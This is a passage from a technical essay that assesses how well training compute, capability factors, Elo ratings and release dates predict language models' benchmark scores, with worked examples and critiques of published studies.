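Even among models trained with one recipe, a task may have no smooth trend to extrapolate. For *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and released their results on 46 tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used those results to sort the tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, were too noisy to follow, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly rose.

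This is a serious warning, but 39% is not the success rate of the method examined here. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss rather than compute, and judged how closely the points followed a trend rather than how well a fit predicted later models. Their standard was also a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task with a sudden S-shaped rise counts as irregular by that standard, although a sigmoid could describe it perfectly well. (Whether anyone could have fitted that sigmoid before the rise is another matter.)

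The models were also small, and a task can look trendless because the models are too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie and colleagues found no trend in one collection of models but did find one in another that covered a wider range of losses. Of ten tasks in both collections, three had clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one collection and followed a clean curve in the other, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer choices. A forecaster who finds a good curve in one setup therefore has to check it again in another.

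### How wrong answers affect the score

Multiple-choice benchmarks have a further problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks through five model families to find where the relation with compute breaks down.

A common way to mark a multiple-choice question is to take the probability the model gives to each listed answer as a continuation of the text, rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and count the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. The rescaling ignores anything else the model might have written. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions before rescaling, but for only about 40% afterwards.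 Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

The rescaling makes scores harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is correct if the other three answers get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probability of the most likely wrong answer will change.

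The 2024 study found that the probabilities of the right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute increases, presumably because a better model rates all the listed answers as more plausible than unrelated text. For example, a small model might give 0.05 to the right answer and 0.04 to the best wrong one, while a larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.12. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability.

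Forecasts should probably take the wrong answers into account, but this is hard to do well. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced their task loss with one that covered all the options, the prediction error on MMLU for the 7B model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%, although it fell on several other tasks. Their power law fit the new loss less well, and small errors in that loss changed the predicted accuracy more. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong answer on each question separately. They leave open whether this would work, since the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

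### Why averages are easier to predict

Gadre and colleagues found individual tasks difficult to predict, but they predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Together, the models in the fit used a twentieth of that model's training compute. Lourie and colleagues used the same collection of models when they found that most individual tasks are irregular.

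One reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If a forecast is 5 points too high on one task and 5 points too low on another, the forecast of their average is exactly right. For n tasks with errors of typical size s, and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two tasks, the typical error of the average is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the forecasts for 17 tasks each have a typical error of 7 points, the error in their average is 1.7 points when the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 3.8 points when their correlation is 0.25. At that correlation, adding more tasks could not reduce the error below 3.5 points. Errors are correlated when one cause affects many tasks, for example when a developer improves its training data and all the forecasts turn out too low.

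Averaged over the eight ladder tasks, the forecast for the 7B model was 64.9% and the actual score was 67.6%. This 2.7-point error is smaller than the typical single-task error of 5.2 points (RMSE), but larger than the roughly 1.8 points expected if the task errors were independent. Six of the eight forecasts were too low, and two of the worst were for the closely related ARC tasks.

Even when errors cancel between tasks, the wrong answers within a task remain a problem. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that changes in the probability of wrong answers do not average out over the questions. A benchmark's accuracy depends on how often some wrong answer gets a higher probability than the right one, and the average probability of the right answer does not determine that, however many questions there are.

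The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues averaged only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten guessing by 10 points or more. The result therefore applies only to tasks on which progress has already started, as with the benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues kept.

### The range the evidence supports

For models trained with one recipe, the tests support forecasts over about two orders of magnitude in compute. Averages over many tasks are the safest to forecast, with errors of about 1 to 3 points in the tests above. A single task can be just as predictable if small models already score above chance and their results are stable, but the ARC forecasts were about 10 points too low at the same distance, and there was no clear sign of this in the fit to the small models. Over three orders of magnitude, the MMLU error grew about ninefold.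 The first step of Meta's forecast for its largest Llama 3 model spanned about 3.6 orders of magnitude, but it was for one benchmark, and the score was near the ceiling.

There is less evidence for models from different developers. Owen's results favor aggregate scores there too, but the controlled tests can't show how far ahead such predictions stay accurate, because differences between training recipes can cause large errors even at the same compute. The largest model predicted in those tests, the 13B model, used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. Applying the two-order rule to today's largest training runs therefore extends it at least two orders of magnitude beyond the compute at which it was tested.

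## Does a capability factor predict better than compute?

A model trained with an inefficient recipe tends to do worse on most benchmarks than its compute suggests. Its results on familiar tests should therefore help to predict its result on a new one. Ruan and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of predictions from capability factors, which summarize such results, with predictions from training compute. In their main tests, the typical error with capability factors was less than half that with compute. But capability factors come from testing the finished model, whereas training compute can be estimated before training.

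### From eight benchmarks to three components

The method starts from a table of 77 models and their scores on eight benchmarks. Five of these are MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Winogrande and XWinograd ask what a pronoun refers to (XWinograd in several languages), and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Ruan and colleagues assume that a few principal components, written together as S, account for nearly all the differences between models in this table. For each benchmark i:

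score on benchmark i ≈ γᵢ · S

The weights γᵢ show how much each component contributes to the benchmark. A second equation relates the components to training compute C within a family of models f:

S ≈ θ_f · log₁₀ C + ν_f

Here θ_f is how much each tenfold increase in compute adds to the components, and ν_f sets the family's starting level. The third equation predicts the target, a benchmark outside the original eight:

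ln( score / (1 − score) ) ≈ β · S + α

Only the second equation depends on the family. Developers can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but models with the same components should get the same score on the target, even if different developers trained them. Substituting the second equation into the third gives the ordinary compute curve, with a separate slope and midpoint for each family.

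The first equation fits the data well. The first three components account for about 97% of the variation in the table, and PC-1 alone accounts for nearly 80%. PC-1 gives every benchmark a positive weight, with the largest for GSM8K (0.55) and the smallest for TruthfulQA (0.08). PC-2 mostly contrasts math and programming with HellaSwag, and PC-3 mostly reflects HumanEval. Ruan and colleagues call the three components general, reasoning and programming capability, respectively, but these names are interpretations of the weights.

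The evidence for the second equation is more mixed. PC-1 rises almost in a straight line with log compute in all 12 plotted families, with R² above 0.9. This is weaker evidence for a family like Llama 2, which has only three models, because a straight line will usually pass close to three rising points. The other components are less regular. PC-2 falls with compute in Llama 2, rises in Pythia and has no relation to compute in Falcon.

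Efficiency differs between model families. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Llama 2 7B scored 43.8%, although Llama 2 7B used about 72 times as much training compute. The true gap is smaller, because the estimate leaves out the compute Microsoft used to generate Phi-1.5's synthetic training text. BLOOM used nearly five times as much compute as Llama 2 7B but scored only 30.9%.

### Expressing capability in FLOP

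A weighted sum of components has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into "Llama-2-equivalent FLOP". This is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question on the target task. They call the weighted sum P, so P = β · S + α, and fit a straight line to the Llama 2 models, P = w · log₁₀ C + b. Solving that line for compute gives the equivalent for any other model:

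log₁₀ (equivalent FLOP) = (P − b) / w

For two-digit multiplication, the published line has w = 2.22 and b = −4.45, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Since the components are themselves weighted sums of benchmark scores, P also has a formula in terms of those scores:

P = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

BLOOM's published scores give P ≈ −0.70. The predicted multiplication score is therefore σ(−0.70), or about 33%. The equivalent compute is 10^((−0.70 + 4.45) / 2.22) ≈ 49 units, or 4.9 × 10²² FLOP. The same calculation gives very different results for two other models.

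| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Llama-2-equivalent (FLOP) | Predicted multiplication score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.2 × 10²³ | 88% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²² | 33% |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²³ | 72% |

Llama 2 70B's Llama-2-equivalent compute is close to its actual compute, as expected for a model from the reference family. BLOOM's is about an eighth of its actual compute, and Phi-2's is about 12 times its actual compute. These ratios apply only to multiplication, because each target task has its own weights. The conversion also adds no information, because a model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOP is calculated from its benchmark scores, even though a graph with that measure on its horizontal axis looks like a compute curve. The researchers revised the paper in July 2024 to make this clearer.

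### The main test

The main test used the default cutoff of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The targets included four BIG-Bench tasks that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes as emergent, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. The two arithmetic tasks had the lower cutoff of 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, and for these the researchers also left GSM8K out of the components because it might have made the predictions too easy.

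They also predicted GSM8K, again leaving it out of the components. They did this once with prompts whose examples contained only answers, and once with examples that showed the reasoning, which leads the model to write out its own steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives RMSE in percentage points, converted from the published mean squared errors.

| Target | Three components | Training compute | Number of parameters |
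|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5.1 | 11.4 | 27.4 |
| Questions in Persian | 3.9 | 9.7 | 16.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13.0 | 27.4 | 72.1 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11.0 | 33.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K, answers only | 2.7 | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 6.9 | 19.2 | 43.6 |

The components predicted every target more accurately than compute did, and the differences are too large to be just rounding or noise in a few scores. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the GSM8K results for components include Mistral models whose training compute is unknown.

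Ruan and colleagues argue that these results also make emergence seem less mysterious. A smooth but steep S-curve can look like a sudden jump when it is sampled by only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. Dozens of models from many families fill in the points between, and models that score only slightly above chance can be enough to locate the rise. The errors of 11 and 13 points on arithmetic are still large, but predictions from compute were off by about 30 points on the same tasks.

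However, a compute cutoff makes the test easier for the components, because some models above the cutoff are less capable than some below it. BLOOM, above the cutoff, scored 30.9% on MMLU, while the more efficient Qwen1.5 4B, below it, scored 56.5%. For some test models, predicting from the components therefore meant interpolating between known levels of capability, while predicting from compute always meant extrapolating.

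The researchers also ran a harder version of the test, which split the models by their score on the target task instead, at several different cutoffs. Averaged over the cutoffs, the components' squared error was less than a third of compute's on both arithmetic tasks and about 40% lower on the Persian questions. On unscrambling words, the two were nearly equal. The way the main test split the models therefore doesn't fully explain the components' advantage, but it probably made that advantage look more consistent than it is.

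### How much depends on using three components

A forecaster using this method has to decide how many components to include. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because three accounted for nearly all the variation, and partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. The second reason uses the test results to choose the method. This matters because other choices did much worse, again in percentage points of RMSE:

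| Target | One component | Two | Three | Four | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 15.8 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Questions in Persian | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 60.0 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 25.5 | 23.5 | 11.0 | 17.6 | 33.2 |

PC-1 alone, the most common capability factor, did worse than compute on two of the four tasks. The result for subtraction depends almost entirely on the third component. The fitted formula for that task gives HumanEval a weight of 20.39 and XWinograd, a test of pronoun resolution, a weight of 34.27, so one extra percentage point on XWinograd raises the predicted log-odds of correct subtraction by about 0.34. It's hard to think of a reason for this, and the weights probably reflect chance differences among a small number of models in the fit.

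The subtraction results also changed a lot with the cutoff. At the default cutoff, which put more models into the fit, the components' error rose from 13.0 to 17.6 points, while compute's fell from 27.4 to 5.3. The researchers regard the test at this cutoff as trivial, but they also say the components still did better, which is wrong for subtraction.

Compute also predicted scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) better than the components did when the models used chain of thought, with an error of 5.7 points compared with 9.8. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over all the tasks removed much of the noise, which agrees with the other evidence that averages are easier to predict from compute. With answers-only prompting on the same tasks, the components again predicted better, with an error of 5.5 points compared with 8.1 for compute.

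Some skills are missing from the eight benchmarks. One target task asked models to rewrite text in the phonetic alphabet. Predictions from the components missed by about 31 points, those from compute by about 65, and those from the number of parameters by about 30. The researchers think this task needs skills that their benchmarks don't cover. A forecaster may not know in advance that a new benchmark needs such skills.

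### The test on models released later

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, with the number of components and all the weights fixed before the next test models existed. To test the formulas, they then collected 20 models, from eight families, released between that publication and 1 September 2024. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.7 orders of magnitude above the default cutoff and 3.3 above the lower cutoff for arithmetic.

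The paper gives no separate error for the new models. Its updated errors appear to cover both the new models and the original test models, so the table compares the errors (RMSE in percentage points) before and after the new models were added.

| Target | Components, original test | Components, with new models | Compute, with new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5.1 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
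| Questions in Persian | 3.9 | 5.7 | 14.5 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11.0 | 9.9 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K, answers only | 2.7 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 6.9 | 7.7 | 21.2 |

If the errors combine both groups, the new models must have been harder to predict than the original ones on four of the six targets. On GSM8K with answers only, the error nearly doubled, and the researchers called those predictions "a bit off". The components still predicted clearly better than compute on every target, which is strong evidence that the choice of three components did not just happen to suit the first set of test models.

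The test covered a wide range of compute but a period of less than four months. Several of the new models, such as Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, were successors to families already in the table, and none came from the later generation of reasoning models. The test therefore provides little evidence about how long the formulas stay accurate as training methods change.

The researchers also tested predictions on three harder benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), predictions from the components had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.8 for predictions from compute. The errors were 4.7 and 11.4 points respectively on the hardest MATH problems, and 3.9 and 16.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers had to fit new curves for these benchmarks, so the results are backtests, not forecasts published in advance. The GPQA errors are small partly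 because the scores were low.

### Predicting GPT-4 as an agent

Capability factors can also predict the scores of closed models whose compute is secret. When Ruan and colleagues tested this on two agent benchmarks, the typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench, where GPT-4 and Claude 2 were held out, and 6.0 points on AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was. HumanEval had the largest weight in both prediction formulas, which makes sense because agents often have to write code or structured commands.

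These predictions are impressive, but the test models are too few to say how accurate the method usually is. Using two components instead of three would have reduced the AgentBoard error to 3.6 points, and using four would have raised it to 13.4. When the researchers held out the best 20% of models on AgentBench instead of the best 10%, the error rose from 1.5 to 7.6 points. The predictions were mostly too low, as we should expect when the test models are the top scorers.

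The inputs were also less uniform than for open models. Apart from HumanEval, the researchers took the closed models' benchmark scores from the developers' own reports, and they estimated some missing Claude scores from the others. They could not compare the components with compute for these models.

### Why compute did worse

The baseline in all these comparisons was a single compute curve for all model families, which ignores their differences in efficiency. In an additional analysis, Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a curve to one family at a time. For the Qwen1.5 family, compute predicted the larger models' word-unscrambling scores to within 1.8 points, but missed by 6.6 points on the Persian questions. For the OPT family, it predicted multiplication scores well but subtraction scores poorly. They conclude that an accurate extrapolation usually requires at least five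 models from a family, and that the result depends heavily on the task.

Few families have that many models, so fitting a separate compute curve for each family is often impossible. The Qwen result suggests that compute is a reasonable predictor within a single family. Much of its error in the main test came from combining families with different efficiencies. The components correct for this because an inefficiently trained model scores lower on the eight benchmarks than others trained with the same compute.

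Training compute also doesn't distinguish between kinds of skill. CodeLlama 7B used more compute than Llama 2 7B because Meta made it by training a Llama 2 model further on code. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B on HumanEval (33.5% compared with 12.8%) but lower on MMLU (31.1% compared with 43.8%). No single measure of scale can predict both changes, but three components can at least represent a model that is better at programming and worse at general knowledge.

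### What the method is good for

The researchers favor capability factors mainly for practical reasons. Anyone can use public models without paying to train new ones, and public models cover a much wider range of compute than a typical single family. PC-1 also distinguishes between models over about five orders of magnitude of compute, whereas large models score near the maximum on HellaSwag and small ones score near chance on MMLU.

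A typical use is to decide whether a new prompting method will still help larger models. A researcher tests small models with and without the method, fits a curve to each set of results, and compares the curves at higher levels of capability. This doesn't need many models if they are chosen carefully. With 12 carefully chosen models, the error on GSM8K with chain of thought was 11.0 points, compared with 6.9 using all 47 models in the main fit and 19.2 when predicting from compute. Choosing 12 models at random gave an error of 22.6 points.

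For this purpose it doesn't matter that the components come from the tested model itself, because the larger models already exist and have scores on the eight benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that their method suits such questions about post-training better than decisions about pretraining. They also warn that it doesn't account for benchmark questions that have leaked into training data. A leak from one of the eight benchmarks would raise a model's components without improving its skills to match, so its predicted score on a new benchmark would be too high.

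### From capability back to compute

To predict the scores of next year's model, a forecaster must first predict its components, as Pimpale and colleagues do for PC-1. The errors from this extra step can be large because the curves are steep. In the published formula for unscrambling words, each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent FLOP adds 2.00 to the logit. If a forecaster expects a score of 50% but underestimates the new model's equivalent compute by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three, the model will score 73%. For three-digit subtraction, where the slope is 5.50, it would score 94% with the same underestimate. The differences between BLOOM, Llama 2 and Phi-2 were all larger than a factor of three.

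A forecaster therefore needs to know how efficient the new model's family is. *Sloth* addresses this by fitting many families and benchmarks together. This pools information across them, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate for each one. The method assumes that a few underlying skills explain the results, and predicts scores from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Those inputs are known before training, so it can make predictions for a planned model. The paper reports accurate predictions for large models, and also uses the estimated skills to predict results on coding and emotional-intelligence tests.

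Sharing information in this way helps only if the families are similar enough. Suppose a forecaster knows the PC-1 of the smallest Qwen1.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and wants to predict the PC-1 of the 72-billion-parameter version. The small model is enough to set the family's level, but the forecaster has to take the slope from another family. In Ruan and colleagues' fits, PC-1 rises by 0.43 per tenfold increase in compute for Qwen1.5, 0.52 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for OPT. The two Qwen models are about 2.3 orders of magnitude apart in compute, so Llama 2's slope would make the prediction about 0.2 too high and OPT's would make it about 0.7 too low. In Llama 2, a difference of 0.7 in PC-1 corresponds to more than a tenfold difference in compute.

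Estimating a model family's efficiency from its smaller members also requires that those members exist and share the larger model's training recipe. A developer can ensure this by training small models first, but an outsider may know little about the larger model beyond its likely release date.

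## Does compute or release date predict better?

For the models that people most want to forecast, a release date is often the only input an outsider has. Of the 62 systems in Costa's records, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A forecast based on release date uses no information about the training run, and it would be useful to know how much accuracy is lost as a result.

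Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn tested this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Their 38 open models came out between March 2023 and September 2024. The six benchmarks were IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH, the hardest MATH problems, GPQA, MUSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They compared six paths to a score:

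- compute → score
- compute → PC-1 → score
- compute → Elo → score
- release date → score
- release date → PC-1 → score
- release date → Elo → score

The direct paths use a single sigmoid. The other four first predict PC-1 or Elo with a straight line.

Every path was tested on the same three expanding windows. The first of the four groups covers most of 2023, and the other three together cover the nine months to September 2024, so the forecasts reach only a few months ahead.

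### Scaled compute

The compute in this test is scaled compute, which corrects for an unbalanced split between model size and training text. The correction relies on a loss formula of the same form as the one in the ladder study, with constants that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the removable part, l, and the question is which N and D reach the same l with the least compute. At the best balance, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens lower the loss by equal amounts, which means that α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β. Combining this with the definition of l gives:

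N = ( A(α + β) / (lβ) )^(1/α)

D = ( B(α + β) / (lα) )^(1/β)

Scaled compute is then 6 × N × D. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, like the smallest Llama 3, has a raw compute of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann's constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the two removable terms are 0.175 and 0.084, and l is 0.259. The best-balanced model with that loss has about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, so the scaled compute is 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. About half of the raw compute was therefore used to reach the same loss with a smaller model.

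The same calculation for two other models in the dataset shows how much the correction varies.

| Model | Released | Raw compute (FLOP) | Scaled compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²³ | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | September 2024 | 5.4 × 10²² | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 0.17 |

The correction removes more than 80% of Llama 3.2 1B's compute but only about a tenth of Llama 2 70B's. For the models in the first two rows, it makes compute a worse predictor of scores. Llama 2 70B had twice the scaled compute of Llama 3 8B but scored 12 points lower. Hoffmann's formula assumes equally good data and methods, and Meta's had improved in the nine months between the two models.

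Compute predicts performance better within a model family than across families. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, related compute to METR time horizons for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but used the same slope for all of them. Raw compute then accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation and scaled compute for 94.9%. The advantage of scaled compute is plausible because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had much less text per parameter than the smallest. However, the fit covers only two families, relies on some horizons inferred from benchmark scores, and does not test predictions of later models.

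### When the later model's own value is available

The first of the two backtests by Pimpale and colleagues is conditional, meaning that it uses the later models' actual values as inputs to the curves. Errors are given as root-mean-square error (RMSE) in percentage points, calculated over all the later models, not only the best ones.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 6.8 |
| Elo | 8.0 |
| Log of scaled compute | 10.2 |
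| Release date | 14.6 |

The two measures of finished models predict best, which agrees with the results for capability factors. Compute beats date by more than 4 points because it at least separates large models from small ones released at the same time. Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B all came out in September 2024 and scored 0.56, 0.32 and 0.17 on MMLU-Pro. A curve based on dates has to predict nearly the same score for all three, and even the best single prediction would leave an RMSE of 16 points.

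### Full forecasts of frontier models

The second backtest covers the whole path and scores only frontier models. These are again RMSE in percentage points.

| Input | Direct | Through PC-1 | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

The two best forecasting paths start from release date, but date predicts better than compute only when the forecast goes through PC-1 or Elo. In the direct fits, compute is slightly better, by 0.6 points.

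Most of the change from the first table probably comes from dropping the small models. Release date predicts the score of a 1-billion-parameter model poorly, but it works fairly well for the best models of their time, because frontier developers tend to increase their budgets together. Without the small models, date's direct error falls from 14.6 to 12.5 points. Compute loses its main advantage, which was distinguishing large models from small ones, and its error rises from 10.2 to 11.9 points.

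The two rows also cover different models, because Pimpale and colleagues define the frontier separately for each input. A model is on the date frontier if no earlier model beats it, and on the compute frontier if no model with less compute does. In the published MMLU-Pro scores, Phi-3-mini, a small model that scored 0.40, is on the compute frontier but not the date frontier, because Llama 3 70B had already scored 0.52. Llama 3 70B is on the date frontier but not the compute frontier, because Qwen2 72B scored 0.54 with less compute. So part of the gap between the rows may be due to the difference in models.

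### A forecast for one model

The published data are enough to work through two of the paths for one model. Suppose someone had forecast the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) from the 28 models released by the end of May. The fits below are simplified versions of the paper's, with straight lines through Elo ratings and logits.

Six of the 28 models were on the date frontier for Elo. A line fitted to those six rises by about 153 points a year and predicts an Elo of 1253 for Qwen2.5 72B, whose actual rating was 1259. A second line, fitted to all 28 models, converts that prediction into an MMLU-Pro score of 0.60. The direct path skips Elo and fits a curve to the seven models on the date frontier for MMLU-Pro.

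| Forecast | Predicted score | Error (actual score 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Release date → score | 0.67 | 11 points too high |
| Release date → Elo → score | 0.60 | 4 points too high |
| No change from the best score in May | 0.52 | 4 points too low |

The extra step may improve the forecast overall because the relation between Elo and the score is fitted to 28 models, including weak ones, while the direct curve is fitted to only seven. But this test covers only one model, and repeating Llama 3 70B's score would have done about as well as the two-step forecast. The frontier had moved by only 4 points in four months, and a method with a typical error of 8 to 10 points can't predict such a small change well.

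### How far to trust the ranking

The results in the second table depend on very few models. On MMLU-Pro, only four models from 2024 are on the date frontier: Qwen1.5 32B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Qwen2.5 72B. The frontier differs between benchmarks, but the same few models recur, so the six benchmarks are not six independent tests. With so little data, the 0.6-point difference between the direct fits is meaningless. The 10-point difference between the two paths through Elo is harder to dismiss, although one odd model, discussed below, may explain much of it.

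Some of the scores are also suspect. In the published table, Qwen2.5 72B gets 0.01 on the hardest MATH problems, while its predecessor, Qwen2 72B, gets 0.38. The newer model is unlikely to have lost the skill, so the marking probably failed to recognize its answers. If it was among the models used to test the forecasts, a sensible forecast of 0.40 would have counted as a miss of 39 points. On GPQA, all 38 models scored between 0.23 and 0.38, and guessing earns 0.25. Any reasonable method will have a small error on that benchmark, so including it in the average makes the methods look more alike.

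The compute estimates contain errors that the release dates do not. The table lists Databricks' DBRX with 132 billion parameters, but DBRX is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 36 billion of them for any one token. A 6ND estimate based on the total is therefore nearly four times too high. Errors like this make compute look like a worse predictor in the backtest, even if actual compute would have predicted well. Forecasters have to work with the same errors, so the backtest is a fair test of estimated compute but a less fair test of actual compute.

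Finally, "frontier" here means the best of the 38 models. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest Elo among them, at 1259. The paper's table lists OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, dated November 2023, at 1256, so the dataset's frontier was around ten months behind the real one. Open models may follow a different path from the closed models ahead of them, for instance because their developers can copy methods that have already worked for others.

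### Elo as a predictor

Elo ratings have a large practical advantage over PC-1 because they also exist for closed models. The same researchers used Elo as an intermediate step in forecasting agent scores. On the usual Elo scale, voters should prefer a model rated 100 points above another about 64% of the time.

Elo and PC-1 agree fairly well across the open models, with an R² of 0.74. Some disagreement is expected because voters respond to how an answer reads, while benchmarks measure only whether it is right. For example, Google's Gemma 2 2B had a higher Elo than Microsoft's Phi-3-small (1140 versus 1102) but a lower MMLU-Pro score (0.25 versus 0.45). PC-1 should therefore predict benchmark scores somewhat better than Elo, and in the first backtest the difference was about a point.

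Forecasts made through Elo had an error of 19.7 points when they started from compute, but only 9.5 when they started from release date. Both use the same kind of step from Elo to score, so the larger error most likely comes from the first step, the line from compute to Elo.

Databricks' Dolly 12B is a likely cause. Its Elo of 822 is 166 points below that of any other model in the set. It also used the least compute of any model from 2023, so no model with less compute could beat it, and it is at the bottom end of the compute line in the first window. From Dolly to OpenChat 3.5, compute rises about fourfold and Elo by 254 points, but from OpenChat 3.5 to Yi 34B, compute rises about eightfold and Elo by only 35. A straight line through all three will be too steep for larger models. Dolly would have little effect on the other paths, because its benchmark scores are low but not extreme and it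 is not on the date frontier, where Vicuna 7B had a higher rating three months earlier.

Pimpale and colleagues don't report this analysis, and only a rerun without Dolly could confirm it. If it is right, the worst number in the table is due more to one weak model from 2023 than to any general fault in predicting Elo from compute.

### What a date might add

The usual argument for using release dates is that they also reflect better methods, which a compute curve leaves out. The backtest is consistent with this argument but doesn't test it, because compute rose with release date over the period. To measure how much of the progress is associated with each, researchers have to compare models that have the same compute or the same release date.

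Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did so with a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models. Their equation is the usual compute curve with two additions:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score is MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. The period effect has one value for each of three periods, and the developer effect has one for each of ten major developers, with the rest grouped by size. Compute accounted for about 32% of the variation in the full set and for 45% among the major developers. The period accounted for 3% to 10%, depending on the sample. This matches the first backtest, which mixed models of all sizes and in which release date predicted worst.

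A period effect can also be expressed as compute. The last period's effect is 0.69, and 10^(0.69 / 0.79) is about 7.5, so a model from early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match one from late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold per year. Extrapolating that rate would be a mistake, because the middle period's effect is 0.70, which means the whole gain came between the first and second periods.

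The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2.2 times, and the underlying effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the larger half of those models, it gives about 50 times. I'd expect the estimate to vary this much in a regression where compute and release date rise together, because a small change in the slope for compute causes a large change in the effect attributed to date.

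Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 between the two. They attribute 2.9 to greater compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the change of developer, with a residual of −1.3. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the figure of 10^27.6 FLOP comes from an outside website's estimates. An overestimate would produce a large negative residual like this one. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute would contribute 2.1 at the same slope.

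They repeated the analysis without those estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best late model, and scale was still the largest contributor. But their compute figure for DeepSeek V3 has the same problem as the one for DBRX. It is 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighteenth as much, and reduces compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5, below the 0.7 for shared progress. The conclusion that compute dominates at the frontier therefore looks weaker than the paper suggests, although refitting with corrected figures would also change the slope.

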